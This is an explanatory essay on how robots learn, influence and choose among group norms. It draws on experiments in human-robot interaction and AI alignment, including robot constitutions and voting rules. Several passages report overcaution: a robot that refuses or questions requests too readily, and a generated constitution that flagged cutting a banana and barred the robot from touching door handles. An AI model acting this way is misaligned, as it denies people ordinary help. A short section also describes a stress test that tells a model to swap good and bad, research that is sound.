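The share of committed agents needed also depends on who meets whom. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents whose choices followed those of four language models. In the most uneven network, the median share needed was 16% when the committed agents sat in random positions, 35% when they had the fewest contacts and 3% when they had the most. A robot that visits every room each day may well have more contacts than any resident.

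Neither experiment included people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, mixed people with language-model agents in a game where random pairs described the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. The table shows how similar the descriptions were at the end, compared with a group of people only:

| Share of agents | Agreement compared with people only |
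|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | about 4% higher |

With few agents, the group agreed on descriptions such as a sitting rabbit. When agents made up 75% of the group, it agreed on triangles and squares, and all the ideas in the final descriptions came from the agents. When agents made up a third or more, people moved towards the agents' way of describing the shape more than the agents moved towards theirs. The agents ran on the same model and described the shape in similar words from the start, an advantage that several robots of the same make would share.

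Other evidence suggests that a single machine may change very little. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), three people and one program each decided how many of their 100 tokens to put into a shared pot. The program gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average. Its strategy made little or no difference to what the 236 participants gave, and labelling it as AI changed contributions by less than five tokens. But participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the program had done. The result may not apply to the residents, who can see which member of the group is holding the tray.

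### When a robot counts its own influence

A robot that influences people can mistake its own effect for a norm. Suppose the robot in the care home thinks there is a 10% chance of a rule that everyone who enters the common room greets the others. It expects greetings from 95% of arrivals if the rule exists and from 50% if it doesn't. There is no such rule. Since a greeting takes almost no effort, the robot says hello to everyone who comes in, just in case. Most people answer out of politeness, which raises the share who greet to 90%.

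Each greeting multiplies the odds of the rule by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, and each silent arrival multiplies them by 0.05/0.50, or 0.1. The table shows what the robot would conclude after 20 typical arrivals:

| Robot's behaviour | Greetings from 20 arrivals | Probability of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 10 | almost 0% |
| Greets first and ignores its influence | 18 | 99% |
| Greets first and allows for its influence | 18 | 7% |

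The last two robots see the same thing. The one that allows for its influence correctly expects 90% of people to answer a greeting even without a rule, so it learns very little from 18 greetings. The other becomes almost certain of a rule that the group doesn't have. It makes this mistake whenever its hellos raise the share of greetings above about 78%. If it then starts to remind people who walk in silently, the share will rise further.

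The robot might eventually be right that the home has a greeting norm. If residents begin to frown at people who come in without greeting anyone, the norm exists, and a visitor would be wise to follow it. The robot would be wrong only about where the norm came from. That matters if the staff later ask it what the residents want, because it would report its own precaution as their custom.

### What the remedies cost

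The simplest remedy is for the robot to ignore any behaviour that comes after its own. In the example, it would discard all 18 greetings and both silences, and its estimate would stay at 10% however long it watched, even if the rule were real.

The robot could instead stay silent at random on half of the arrivals and count only those. Five greetings in ten of these arrivals would be enough to rule out the norm. If the norm did exist, though, the robot would have broken it ten times to find out. The test also fails if people keep the new habit when the robot is silent, because with nine greetings in ten, the robot would again reach 78%.

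A robot that watched for a few weeks before taking part would have a record of how people behaved before it had much effect on them. This works better for rules about chairs and queues than for rules that come up only when somebody tries something new. The record also goes out of date, so a robot that relies on it could miss a later change to the snack order.

When a group includes several robots, each robot could leave the others out of its count. Jiro would then learn only from the student, but the student might still be repeating Taro. To detect this, the robots would need a shared log of who did what first. In a care home, that log would be a detailed record of the residents' behaviour.

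Designers could also make robots yield more. When agents made up a third of the group, Chen and colleagues instructed some of them to adopt more of their partners' wording. Agreement didn't change significantly, and the agents' influence on the ideas, relative to their influence on the words, fell by 43%. When agents were told to keep their own wording instead, that relative influence more than doubled and agreement fell by about 10%. Yielding seems to do little harm here, but a robot that yields to everyone will also adopt a bad habit quickly and make it look more common.

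Telling people they are dealing with a machine is unlikely to be enough. People in the description game at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI, but they adopted it as it became common in the group.

Jackson and Williams want robots to check whether a requested act is acceptable before asking for details. When a request is improper, they suggest trying a refusal, or a question that draws attention to the norm, such as whether the person really wants the computer knocked over. A robot that refuses or questions too readily will annoy people with legitimate requests, such as a resident whose neighbour has asked her to collect the letters.

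### Whether there was a norm to find

All of these remedies assume that the group already had its own norms, which the robot should learn without changing. Pham instead sees a group as always negotiating how to live together, and a robot as having no fixed social meaning until the group gives it one. On this view, the robot has no finished set of rules to discover, and its influence is part of how the group works out what it wants.

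As evidence, Pham describes experiments with a small robot on a whiteboard that nodded, shook its head and followed people with its gaze during a group task. The researchers varied whether the robot belonged to an outside body, one member or the whole group. Its behaviour stayed the same, but people saw it variously as an ally, an outsider, a shared resource or somebody's mouthpiece. Care home residents might therefore accept a reminder from a robot they had bought together but resent the same reminder from the management's robot.

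This supports Pham's view of the robot's role, but not the stronger idea that there are no norms to find. The residents avoided the window chair before any robot arrived, so a robot that made them stop would have changed a norm that already existed. Pham also wants designers to take responsibility for the kind of group life their robots encourage, which would be hard without some idea of what the group was like before.

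Norms about the robot itself fit Pham's account much better. *Human Group Presence, Group Characteristics, and Group Norms Affect Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) reports on 2,714 people observed near a robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. People who would otherwise have been unlikely to approach the robot were more likely to do so if others in their group did. In the same way, residents will have to settle whether to thank the robot, whether it may interrupt and whether it has a place in the snack line. Nobody in the home had rules about these things before the robot came, so a robot that subtracted its own influence would have nothing to learn about them.

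## Which of a group's norms a robot should follow

A robot that knew every norm of the care home, and had allowed for its own influence on them, would still have to decide which ones to follow. Much of the work on norm-learning robots assumes that it should follow them all. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

- People accept robots that keep the local norms, and can predict what those robots will do.
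- A robot can learn a group's norms from the group's conduct.
- Therefore, a robot in the group should follow the group's norms.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that a group's members ought to do what the group enforces. A robot might learn that nobody on the night shift answers the bell of a resident who complains a lot, and that the staff frown at a colleague who answers it. The staff would gladly accept a robot that ignored the bell too, but their acceptance wouldn't show that the robot should ignore it.

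### How people react to robots that break norms

Lawrence (2023), in *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, had 60 people play a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. For half of them, Fetch rammed two boxes marked "Fragile", kept searching into the participant's turn, made a loud noise in a laboratory where everyone had to be quiet, and stole a cup from the participant's bin. These are the average ratings afterwards:

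| Rating (possible range) | Fetch kept the norms | Fetch broke them | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (5–25) | 14.65 | 12.57 | 0.046 |
| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.55 | 14.80 | 0.0025 |
| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.58 | 35.03 | 0.042 |
| Competence (5–25) | 18.94 | 17.87 | 0.18 |
| Warmth (5–25) | 13.23 | 13.30 | 0.93 |

The rise in discomfort, about 0.8 standard deviations, is fairly convincing. The differences in trust and enjoyment are borderline, given that Lawrence compared six ratings.

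A bigger problem is that Fetch often won when it broke the norms and usually lost when it kept them. Participants also believed that each object they found was worth $2, and the norm-breaking robot stole one. They may have trusted it less because it had beaten and robbed them, which they would dislike whether or not they cared about norms as such. A better test would have the robot break a harmless rule with nothing at stake.

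Earlier experiments that Lawrence reviews had mixed results. People who played rock-paper-scissors against a cheating robot judged its character harshly but also talked to it more. Viewers in one video study trusted norm-following robots more, while viewers in another tended to dismiss violations such as cutting in line as unintentional. *Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* notes that people have generally preferred norm-following robots, but only in the specific scenarios researchers tested.

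Following norms isn't the only way to be predictable, either. A tram is very easy to predict, and it has no manners at all.

The premise about learning is also only partly true so far, since the newcomers in NormGym and in the simulated orchard often learned rules that didn't exist. Better models may fix this, but they won't give a robot a reason to comply. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* separates learning what a rule is from being motivated to keep it, and its experiments test only the learning. The agents complied because the programmers had attached a penalty to each violation.

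### Why a robot might keep a pointless rule

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that a robot should be careful about skipping arbitrary norms, even though they look like the easiest ones to skip. It describes the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A robot that learned to make arrows could easily leave out the smoke and the dark feathers, since a cold arrow flies just as well. But the Awá mock the one man who uses bright feathers, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

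Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such rules "silly" and suggest that they show who enforces norms. A villager can safely see every day whether her neighbours object to a bright feather, but she rarely sees whether they would stand up to a thief, and finding out can be risky.

To test this idea, they simulated groups of 100 agents. In each encounter, an outsider may break a rule at one member's expense while another member looks on. Some members always punish violations and others never do, and the outsider complies only if the onlooker is a punisher. With an important rule, the potential victim gains 1 point if the outsider complies and loses 1 if not. With a silly rule, nothing happens to her either way. Staying in the group therefore pays only if more than half of the members are punishers. When members have recently lost confidence in one another, each estimates that share as follows:

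estimated share = (1.2 + punishers seen) / (2 + encounters seen)

She starts by estimating that 60% of onlookers are punishers, but with little confidence. Suppose that estimate is correct. In a group without silly rules, there is a 40% chance that her first onlooker isn't a punisher. If so, her estimate falls to 1.2/3, or 40%, which gives her a reason to leave a group worth staying in. If nine out of ten encounters involve silly rules, she sees about ten onlookers for every important encounter. The chance that her estimate is below half after those ten is only 17%.

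In the simulations, about 75% of the groups with that many silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before they stabilised. When only 40% of members were punishers, and everyone was better off leaving, the groups with many silly rules broke up faster. These benefits depended on silly rules lowering payoffs only slightly, because punishers gave up a small part of their payoff in every encounter to show that they were punishers. When members already knew one another well, silly rules only lowered payoffs.

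Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) found in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* that such rules can also give agents practice at enforcement. Their agents used reinforcement learning to collect berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds was poisonous, but the poison took 100 steps to act, after which every berry was worth only 1 point. The delay made it hard to work out which kind was poisonous. In some groups, eating the poisonous kind was taboo. The other agents saw anyone who ate it change colour, and an agent that punished the eater gained 15 points while the eater lost 35. An agent that punished an innocent one lost 20 points.

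The taboo on poison helped the agents. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry helped further, because it gave agents more violations to practise on, so they learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably. This advantage appeared in the middle stages of learning. A later version of the work, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, likewise concludes that apparently pointless rules can indirectly improve welfare. However, the programmers chose the taboos, marked the violators and rewarded the punishers, so the experiment doesn't show that groups would arrive at useful taboos by themselves.

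These results are a reason for a group to have some arbitrary norms, but a weaker reason for a robot to follow them. A villager who sees a robot obey the dress code learns nothing about whether her human neighbours would help her against a thief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open whether large numbers of machines that ignore arbitrary norms would weaken a group. Self-driving cars might if they filled a motorway, but a single robot in a care home probably wouldn't.

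A more practical reason to comply is that a robot often can't tell which rules are pointless. Köster and colleagues mention the Latin American custom of adding ash to the pot when cooking maize. People who do this generally can't explain why, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. A kitchen robot that left out the ash to save time could make a family ill. If a rule is easy to keep, the robot may as well keep it. When keeping every rule would be very difficult or harmful, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend giving up the silly ones first. In a fire, the care robot should cross the good carpet even if residents never let anything on wheels cross it.

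None of this justifies a norm that hurts people. A harmless rule, such as one about hats, would show who enforces norms just as well as a rule that makes some people step off the path for others.

### Objections to copying the group

The norms a robot follows come from particular people, who may not notice that others live differently. A west European company might have its robot receptionist ask visitors to uncover their faces, which could offend a Muslim woman who wears a veil. Consulting a wider range of people would catch this mistake but not all similar ones, so the robot should also be ready to drop a request when somebody declines.

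Designers may also impose norms on users for the users' own good. A robot that ignores commands containing swear words forces people to watch their language, even though their swearing harms nobody. The objection is to enforcing a norm on others, so the robot can avoid swearing itself and still fetch tea for a resident who swears.

Letting users vote on the norms avoids this paternalism but lets a majority impose its wishes on everybody else. If 51% of the residents want a knock on the door at seven, the other 49% have to wake up too. Majorities have also supported much worse norms, including racial segregation. Often the robot can avoid the conflict by knocking only for those who want it. Residents need to decide together only about things they share, such as the television, and nobody's basic rights should depend on the result.

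Votes and surveys can also misrepresent what people want. In *pluralistic ignorance*, many members of a group privately dislike a norm but follow it because each believes that the others support it. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found this among students who joined in heavy drinking. A robot that learned from the students' conduct would help serve drinks and make the norm look even more popular. It could instead ask each student in private and tell the group only the totals.

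People can also sincerely reject a norm and keep following it out of habit. Staff who believe in equality may still pay more attention to instructions in a male voice. If they choose the robot's voice by what seems to work, they will probably give it a male voice for giving orders and a female one for comforting people. Designers could give more weight to what the staff say they value, but this might irritate staff who dislike being reminded that they fall short of their own principles.

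Another objection is that norms go out of date. In 2020, many Europeans stopped shaking hands within weeks, and a robot that had learned from earlier behaviour would have kept offering its hand. Constant relearning only partly solves this, because the first people to abandon a norm look just like people who are breaking it. Other people's reactions help to tell them apart, since people object less often as a norm weakens, and so does knowing the norm's purpose. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses Anthropic's principles for its models, which contrast predictable rules that can fail in unforeseen situations with judgment that can adapt. But a robot that relies on judgment is harder to predict, and predictability was one of the reasons for it to conform.

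A robot can also create new norms while following existing ones. If it copies a nurse's bedside manner, patients have to remember not to ask it for painkillers, and they may come to accept a machine's sympathy as good enough. But a rude robot would also change norms, so this is mainly an objection to giving robots such jobs.

These objections don't justify ignoring norms altogether. But the replies all rely on something other than what the group enforces, such as rights, private opinions or the purpose of a rule, so enforcement alone can't make a norm right. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) instead treats many human rules as stored answers to the question of what the people affected would agree to. An AI system can usually save time by following the stored answer, and return to the question when circumstances change. For example, an "emergency vehicles only"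 sign may no longer matter once the emergency is over. On this view, the robot should also ask whether the people a norm disadvantages would agree to it.

### Who steps off the path

In *What's appropriate?!*, Fiedler asks how robots should behave in a Berlin park, among joggers, dog owners, elderly women and teenagers playing loud music. A single set of manners would reflect the norms of whoever chose it, but a robot that varied its manners by person could be racist, for instance by speaking German to elderly women and English to a person of colour. Fiedler concludes that robots shouldn't copy oppressive norms, even widely accepted ones.

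Imagine a park where street sellers step onto the grass whenever residents of the nearby villas come along the path. A seller who stays on the path gets angry looks, so this is an injunctive norm as well as a descriptive one. A litter-collecting robot has observed that sellers step aside for it 95% of the time and residents 30% of the time. It loses 3 seconds when it gives way, and 10 seconds when neither side does and it has to stop. Its expected delay if it keeps going is:

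towards a seller: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 seconds

towards a resident: 0.70 × 10 = 7 seconds

A robot programmed only to save time will therefore give way to residents and drive straight at sellers. It can do this without being told to treat the two groups differently and without a rule about who deserves to go first. Every seller who jumps aside also confirms its estimate that sellers will move.

### Answering an insult

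A robot that hears sexist abuse faces conflicting norms. Many groups disapprove of insults but also expect women to stay polite when insulted. In Uppsala University's *Social robots can help breaking norms* (2024), the researcher Katie Winkle says designers have traditionally made assistants such as Siri submissive and female, so they answer just as politely when users shout at them.

Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, tested three robot responses to abuse on 311 Swedish pupils aged 10 to 15. The pupils watched a video in which a robot with a female face and voice encourages girls to study robotics, and a young man insults it. In the version for older pupils, he adds that girls should be in the kitchen. The robot either says "I won't respond to that", argues that mixed teams make better robots,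 or insults him back.

Girls found the robot most credible when it argued and least credible when it refused to respond. Boys' credibility ratings didn't depend on the reply. Boys who saw the robot argue agreed less afterwards that girls find computer science harder (1.41, down from 1.66, on a scale from 0 to 4), but their interest in learning about robotics also fell, from 2.56 to 2.20. Girls' interest fell significantly only after the counter-insult, from 2.42 to 2.00. Winkle and colleagues made about two dozen such before-and-after comparisons, so about one would probably look significant by chance. The fall in girls' interest (p < 0.001) is more reliable than the change in boys' bias (p = 0.023).

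In *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, Winkle, Jackson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 225 adults in the United States, Sweden and Japan. The robot was again more credible when it argued than when it refused. The data were about eight times as likely if the two replies differed in credibility as if they didn't. The evidence on the counter-insult was inconclusive, and no reply noticeably changed participants' gender bias.

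The researchers also asked the adults to choose the best kind of reply from a list. The most popular choice in every country was to show understanding without apologising, which 43% of Japanese men and 82% of American women preferred. About a quarter of the Japanese participants wanted the robot to apologise as well, but no woman in Sweden or the United States did. The list didn't include a reasoned argument, so it isn't clear how many would have preferred one.

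The robot's apparent gender may matter too. According to *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2023), later work on robots that challenge stereotypes found that the robots' effects depended on the stereotype and on the genders of the robot, the person it was talking to and the viewer.

People also disagree about whether it is the robot's job to respond to sexist language. In *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, Mott (2024) found that some people consider responding everyone's responsibility, while others think it depends on one's role. Participants worried that a bad reply could harm bystanders or shift the blame to the wrong person. Some accepted an unusually harsh reply if it protected somebody.

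### Five policies

A designer could choose among at least five policies:

| Policy | In the park | When it hears abuse | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every norm | Gives way to residents and expects sellers to move | Stays polite, and apologises where people expect it | Supports unfair norms |
| Follow norms within a fixed moral and legal floor | Treats sellers and residents alike, but keeps the park's harmless customs | Never joins in, but replies only if the floor requires it | Somebody has to write the floor, and will miss some cases |
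| Abstain | Stops until the path is clear | Refuses to respond | Slow, and people may take silence for approval |
| Object aloud | Tells sellers that they needn't move | Argues with the speaker | Can cause trouble for the people it defends |
| Use norms made for robots | Gives way to everyone | Gives a standard reply, whoever is speaking | People have to learn the robot's norms |

Following every norm works well in the snack line, where the norm is fair and the robot gains nothing by questioning it. This policy fails in both harder cases because the people who enforce the norm aren't the people it harms.

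A floor would slow the robot in the park only slightly. If the robot gave way to sellers as it does to residents, it would lose an extra 2.5 seconds each time, or about four minutes for every hundred sellers. Deciding what else belongs in the floor is harder. Fiedler suggests starting from values such as fairness, privacy and human agency, or from what helps people to flourish, but says that both approaches remain largely conceptual. The law is little help so far. Fiedler notes that German rules limit the sounds of robots in traffic to warnings, so a robot needs a special permit to say hello.

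A robot that abstains still affects people. If it stops in the middle of a narrow path, somebody has to walk round it, and by the park's custom that will be the seller. In the classroom video, girls found refusing to respond the least credible reply.

The evidence for objecting aloud is strongest when somebody insults the robot, provided that the robot gives a reason and doesn't insult him back. In the park, objecting could backfire. A robot that tells a seller to stay on the path draws attention to her, and she has to deal with the annoyed residents after it has driven off. A robot that is ready to object also has to listen to everyone's conversations, and Mott's participants raised concerns about privacy and surveillance.

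A norm made for robots seems better than any of these for settling who goes first. A robot that gives way to everyone doesn't have to decide who is a seller, and people can learn its rule after meeting it once or twice. It might get stuck on a busy Sunday, but that would mainly mean that litter goes uncollected. A designer could combine this norm with a minimum rule against serious harm, a reasoned reply to abuse, and ordinary local customs about hats and snack lines. Sellers would no longer have to jump out of the robot's way, though they would still step onto the grass for residents.

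## Who decides which norms count

Imagine a care home with 12 residents and 5 staff, where a robot looks after the television in the common room. The staff want it to switch the television off at nine so that the night shift can help people to bed. All the residents want to see the end of the film, but only four of them ever tell the robot. In one month, staff correct it 30 times in favour of switching off at nine, and residents correct it 10 times against. What the robot takes to be the home's norm depends on how it counts:

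| Method | Result | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Count corrections | 30 to 10 | Off at nine |
| Count the people who made corrections | 5 to 4 | Off at nine |
| Count everyone | 5 to 12 | On until the film ends |
| Ask the manager | One answer | On, but without sound after nine |

The programmers' choice of learning rule determines whose norm the robot follows, though they may not have considered that when choosing it. If switching the television off earns a reward of +1 for each correction in favour and −1 for each correction against, the average reward is (30 − 10) / 40 = +0.5, so the robot switches it off. If the rule instead gives each of the 17 people equal weight, the average is (5 − 12) / 17 = −0.41, and the television stays on. Staff corrected the robot six times each on average, and residents less than once, partly because staff are on their feet at nine o'clock and used to giving instructions.

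The result is even more lopsided if the robot assumes that everyone shares the same norms, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner does. Suppose it expects 80% of corrections to favour switching off if that is the norm, and 20% if it isn't. Each correction in favour multiplies the odds that it is the norm by 4, and each one against divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, the robot ends the month at 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one, having treated the residents' objections as noise.

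### Asking people in advance

The home could ask people what they want before the robot arrives. Researchers tried this while acting as the developers of a hypothetical care robot. They asked 304 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, about 12 possible actions. They excluded people who failed a control question or didn't appear to be in the United States, which left 223.

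In the survey, a patient called Annie refuses her medicine. Without it she will develop one of eight illnesses, ranging from mildly impaired vision to acute schizophrenia. The survey listed twelve possible responses to her refusal. Six affected her privacy, up to texting people on a list she couldn't change. The other six affected her autonomy, from accepting her decision to holding her down and giving her the medicine by force. Respondents ranked the twelve by invasiveness, then marked the ones they would permit for each illness.

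Agreement on the rankings was 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). For about half of the 96 combinations of action and illness, more than 75% of respondents agreed on whether to permit the action. Agreement on a yes-or-no question can't fall below 50%, so 75% is weaker agreement than it sounds. The researchers had been aiming for rules that almost everyone accepted.

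They still found enough agreement for five rules. The robot should always repeat its request and never restrain anyone. It should always do something if the patient risks acute schizophrenia. For the three most serious illnesses, it should record the refusal and tell a doctor or a trusted person. For the four mildest, it shouldn't restrict the patient, for example by blocking the doorway or taking away her television.

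People disagreed about small intrusions on privacy when the illness was mild and large intrusions when it was severe. They also disagreed about how far the robot could restrict a patient who risked a severe illness. A nurse might hesitate in these cases too. The disagreement didn't shrink when the researchers accounted for differences in how invasive people thought each action was.

The main objection is that the wrong people answered the survey. Their median age was 34, nobody was over 67, and few worked in health care. The researchers expect more agreement about a real robot in a particular place. A home could run its own survey, since a response typically costs less than a dollar. But the majority could still overrule a minority that might include Annie.

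### What developers bring with them

Developers decide what the robot can notice and do before anyone surveys the residents. In *What Norms Are Social Robots Reflecting?*, Tanqueray and Larsson (2023) studied what guides these decisions. Tanqueray spent a week observing the 2021 online conference on human-robot interaction and interviewed three developers for one to two hours each.

The only law or guideline that any of the developers could name was the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One developer said the law made it harder to collect data from anyone except her colleagues and herself. Another joked that his robot had a random button because of the law, and he didn't know why. One compared her position with that of doctors, who have strict regulations to guide them.

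Developers therefore relied heavily on one another and on established institutions. One interviewee tried out her solutions on colleagues, more often during the pandemic. In a project on robots for children in hospital, the developers first asked medical staff what the robot could be used for, and later showed them a prototype. They also asked the children for their opinions of the robot. If developers worked this way in the care home, the manager would define the problem and the residents would comment on the solution.

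Tanqueray and Larsson acknowledge that three interviews and one online conference can't show how common these habits are. They also didn't examine any finished robots to see whose norms ended up in them. But SONAR and Pepper fit the pattern, since their norms came from designers and an experimenter.

Developers must make some of these choices to build the first version. Tanqueray and Larsson want critical scholars, lawyers and policymakers to help make them. That would involve more experts but wouldn't by itself include any residents.

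### Rules written by the maker

A maker can also write the robot's rules in plain language, so that people can read and change them. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), and they call such a set of rules a constitution. A language model reads the constitution and judges whether an instruction to the robot would violate it.

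Software wrote most of the rules. It started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices and added something hazardous to each, such as a chainsaw on a table. A language model then generated instructions a robot there might receive and wrote rules against the undesirable ones. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being. The program kept a rule only if the constitution didn't already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict.

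To revise a rule, the language model generates a situation in which the rule gives a bad result, adds an amendment, and looks for another such situation. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which could stop it from performing life-saving surgery. The amendment requires the robot to minimise harm.

Sermanet and colleagues tested 339 constitutions by comparing the judgments of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, with those of people. They then repeated the test after telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying its constitution. The table shows how often the model agreed with people:

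| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Short "good person" rule, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| The same rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The constitution with the best average, 84.3%, got most of its lead from the swapped test. In the normal test, it scored only about four points higher than the model without a constitution, which also had to answer a vaguer question. The three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in that test. A long constitution therefore seems to do more to protect a robot against tampering than to improve its grasp of what people want.

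The longest constitution is about 50,000 words long, so few residents would check it. A set of 32 rules inspired by science fiction averaged 82.3% and is about 2,000 words long, short enough to go through at a residents' meeting. In the companion paper, *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), similar rules raised agreement from 79.4% to 95.8%, but the test questions also came from science fiction.

Written rules also need interpretation. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as a problem because its constitution protected fragile items. Another generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues consider this a severe restriction in general but possibly right for a healthcare facility. They want people to review and edit the rules, and they don't propose one constitution for all robots. They expect each organisation using the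 rules to need its own vote among the people concerned, so the care home would have to decide who those people are.

Google DeepMind has since added tests, including ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A robot that was uncertain about the television would still need to know which person to ask.

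### Three voting rules, three winners

A home that holds a vote also has to choose a voting rule. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, recommend drawing on social choice theory, which studies how groups can combine their members' judgments into one decision. One of their examples has 23 voters and three options. Suppose that a larger home received the same ballots when it asked what the robot should put on after dinner:

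| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | News | News | Film | Music | Music |
| Second choice | Film | Music | Music | News | Film |
| Third choice | Music | Film | News | Film | News |

Under the *Borda count*, a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one. Music wins with 25 points, ahead of film with 24 and news with 20.

*Instant runoff* eliminates music, which has the fewest first choices. Four of music's six voters prefer news to film and two prefer film, so news wins by 12 votes to 11.

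*Ranked pairs* compares two options at a time. A majority prefers news to film (12 to 11), another prefers film to music (13 to 10), and a third prefers music to news (15 to 8). These preferences form a cycle, so the method drops the one with the smallest majority, news over film, and film wins.

No voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship can meet three conditions at once: producing a consistent ranking from any set of ballots, respecting unanimous preferences, and ranking any two options using only how people rank those two.

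Developers may choose a voting rule without realizing it. Conitzer and colleagues point out that some standard ways of training language models on people's preferences implicitly use the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys later work, including proofs that some alignment methods lack desirable properties of a voting rule.

People can also exaggerate to get their way. Suppose the five staff want the television off at nine, four residents want ten and eight want eleven. The average is about 10:11. If all five staff claim to want six, the average falls to about 9:18. The median, the ninth of the 17 times in order, is ten in both cases. Conitzer and colleagues recommend the median in such situations because nobody can bring the result closer to their own preference by misreporting it.

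They leave open whether every voice should count equally. A night nurse might ask for her opinion to count for more because she has to get everyone to bed, and a resident who just repeats a neighbour's opinion adds little information. A group that disagrees strongly can split up and use separate systems. The care home might put a second television in another room, though the residents would then spend less time together.

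### What a vote can miss

If asked where they would most like to sit, most of the home's residents might name the armchair by the window, but they all leave it to its usual occupant. A robot that added up their preferences would draw up a rota for the chair and break the norm.

The residents do have preferences, but the norm consists of what they expect of one another. For this reason, Wynn and colleagues object to current alignment methods, which fit a model to individuals, or to some aggregate of them, and miss the dynamics of the group.

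*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds that a ranking records what people chose but not why. Two residents might both vote against late films, one because the noise keeps her awake and the other because he thinks the staff should finish on time. Headphones would solve her problem but not his. Edelman and colleagues don't think plain text solves the problem either. One public consultation on rules for AI produced the principle that "The AI should be fun", which gives a robot little guidance.

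A defender of voting could reply that the home asked the wrong question. The home could instead ask each resident, "Would you object if someone else took the chair?" and "Do you think the others would?" Social choice theory covers judgments like these as well as preferences. Comparing the two sets of answers would also reveal any pluralistic ignorance.

### Institutions that settle disputes

Even the results of a good vote go out of date. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who co-wrote *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* and *Reading the Room*, argues in *Alignment is social* (2025) that static documents such as constitutions are not enough. She wants AI systems to follow a society's shared judgments as they change, and suggests that these systems may need new digital institutions to help interpret those judgments.

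People already use institutions to decide which norms count. A referee decides what counts as a foul for both teams, even if half the players disagree. In the care home, a council of residents and staff could decide about the television and post its decision where the robot can look it up. The robot would no longer have to infer a norm from 40 corrections, and it could tell an annoyed nurse whose decision it was following.

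But a council's decision, like a law, can be in force without being a norm. If the staff keep switching the television off by hand at nine, and the residents put up with it, the robot would still need normative competence to notice this and report it to the council. The newcomers that Wynn and colleagues tested often couldn't tell an enforced rule from a quirk, so their reports would be unreliable.

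Edelman and colleagues describe a procedure for finding common ground, which researchers have tried with the public. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Some people who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" turned out to care about whether she could talk to mentors with more experience of life.

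Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one of these values to another in that situation. A program combines the judgments into a network, the *moral graph*, and identifies the values that people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

That is encouraging, but the participants were judging a chatbot's advice to somebody else, while residents would have to live with the result every evening. The interviewer filters out slogans and anything that is only a means to an end, so its designers decide what counts as a value. Someone who sincerely wants the Bible to settle the question may feel that the interview has replaced her view with a milder one. Edelman and colleagues respond to this sort of worry by arguing that every method of collecting values relies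 on some idea of what a value is, and that it is better to make that idea explicit. They also say their broader approach is still mostly theoretical.

### What law and safety standards settle

Some safety rules aren't up to the group. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) cites two international standards, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1, that grade how reliable a machine's safety functions must be. According to Parada, a key requirement of the standards for robots that work beside people is that the robot stops safely when someone comes too close. Residents therefore can't vote to let a robot keep moving when a man with a walking frame steps in front of it.

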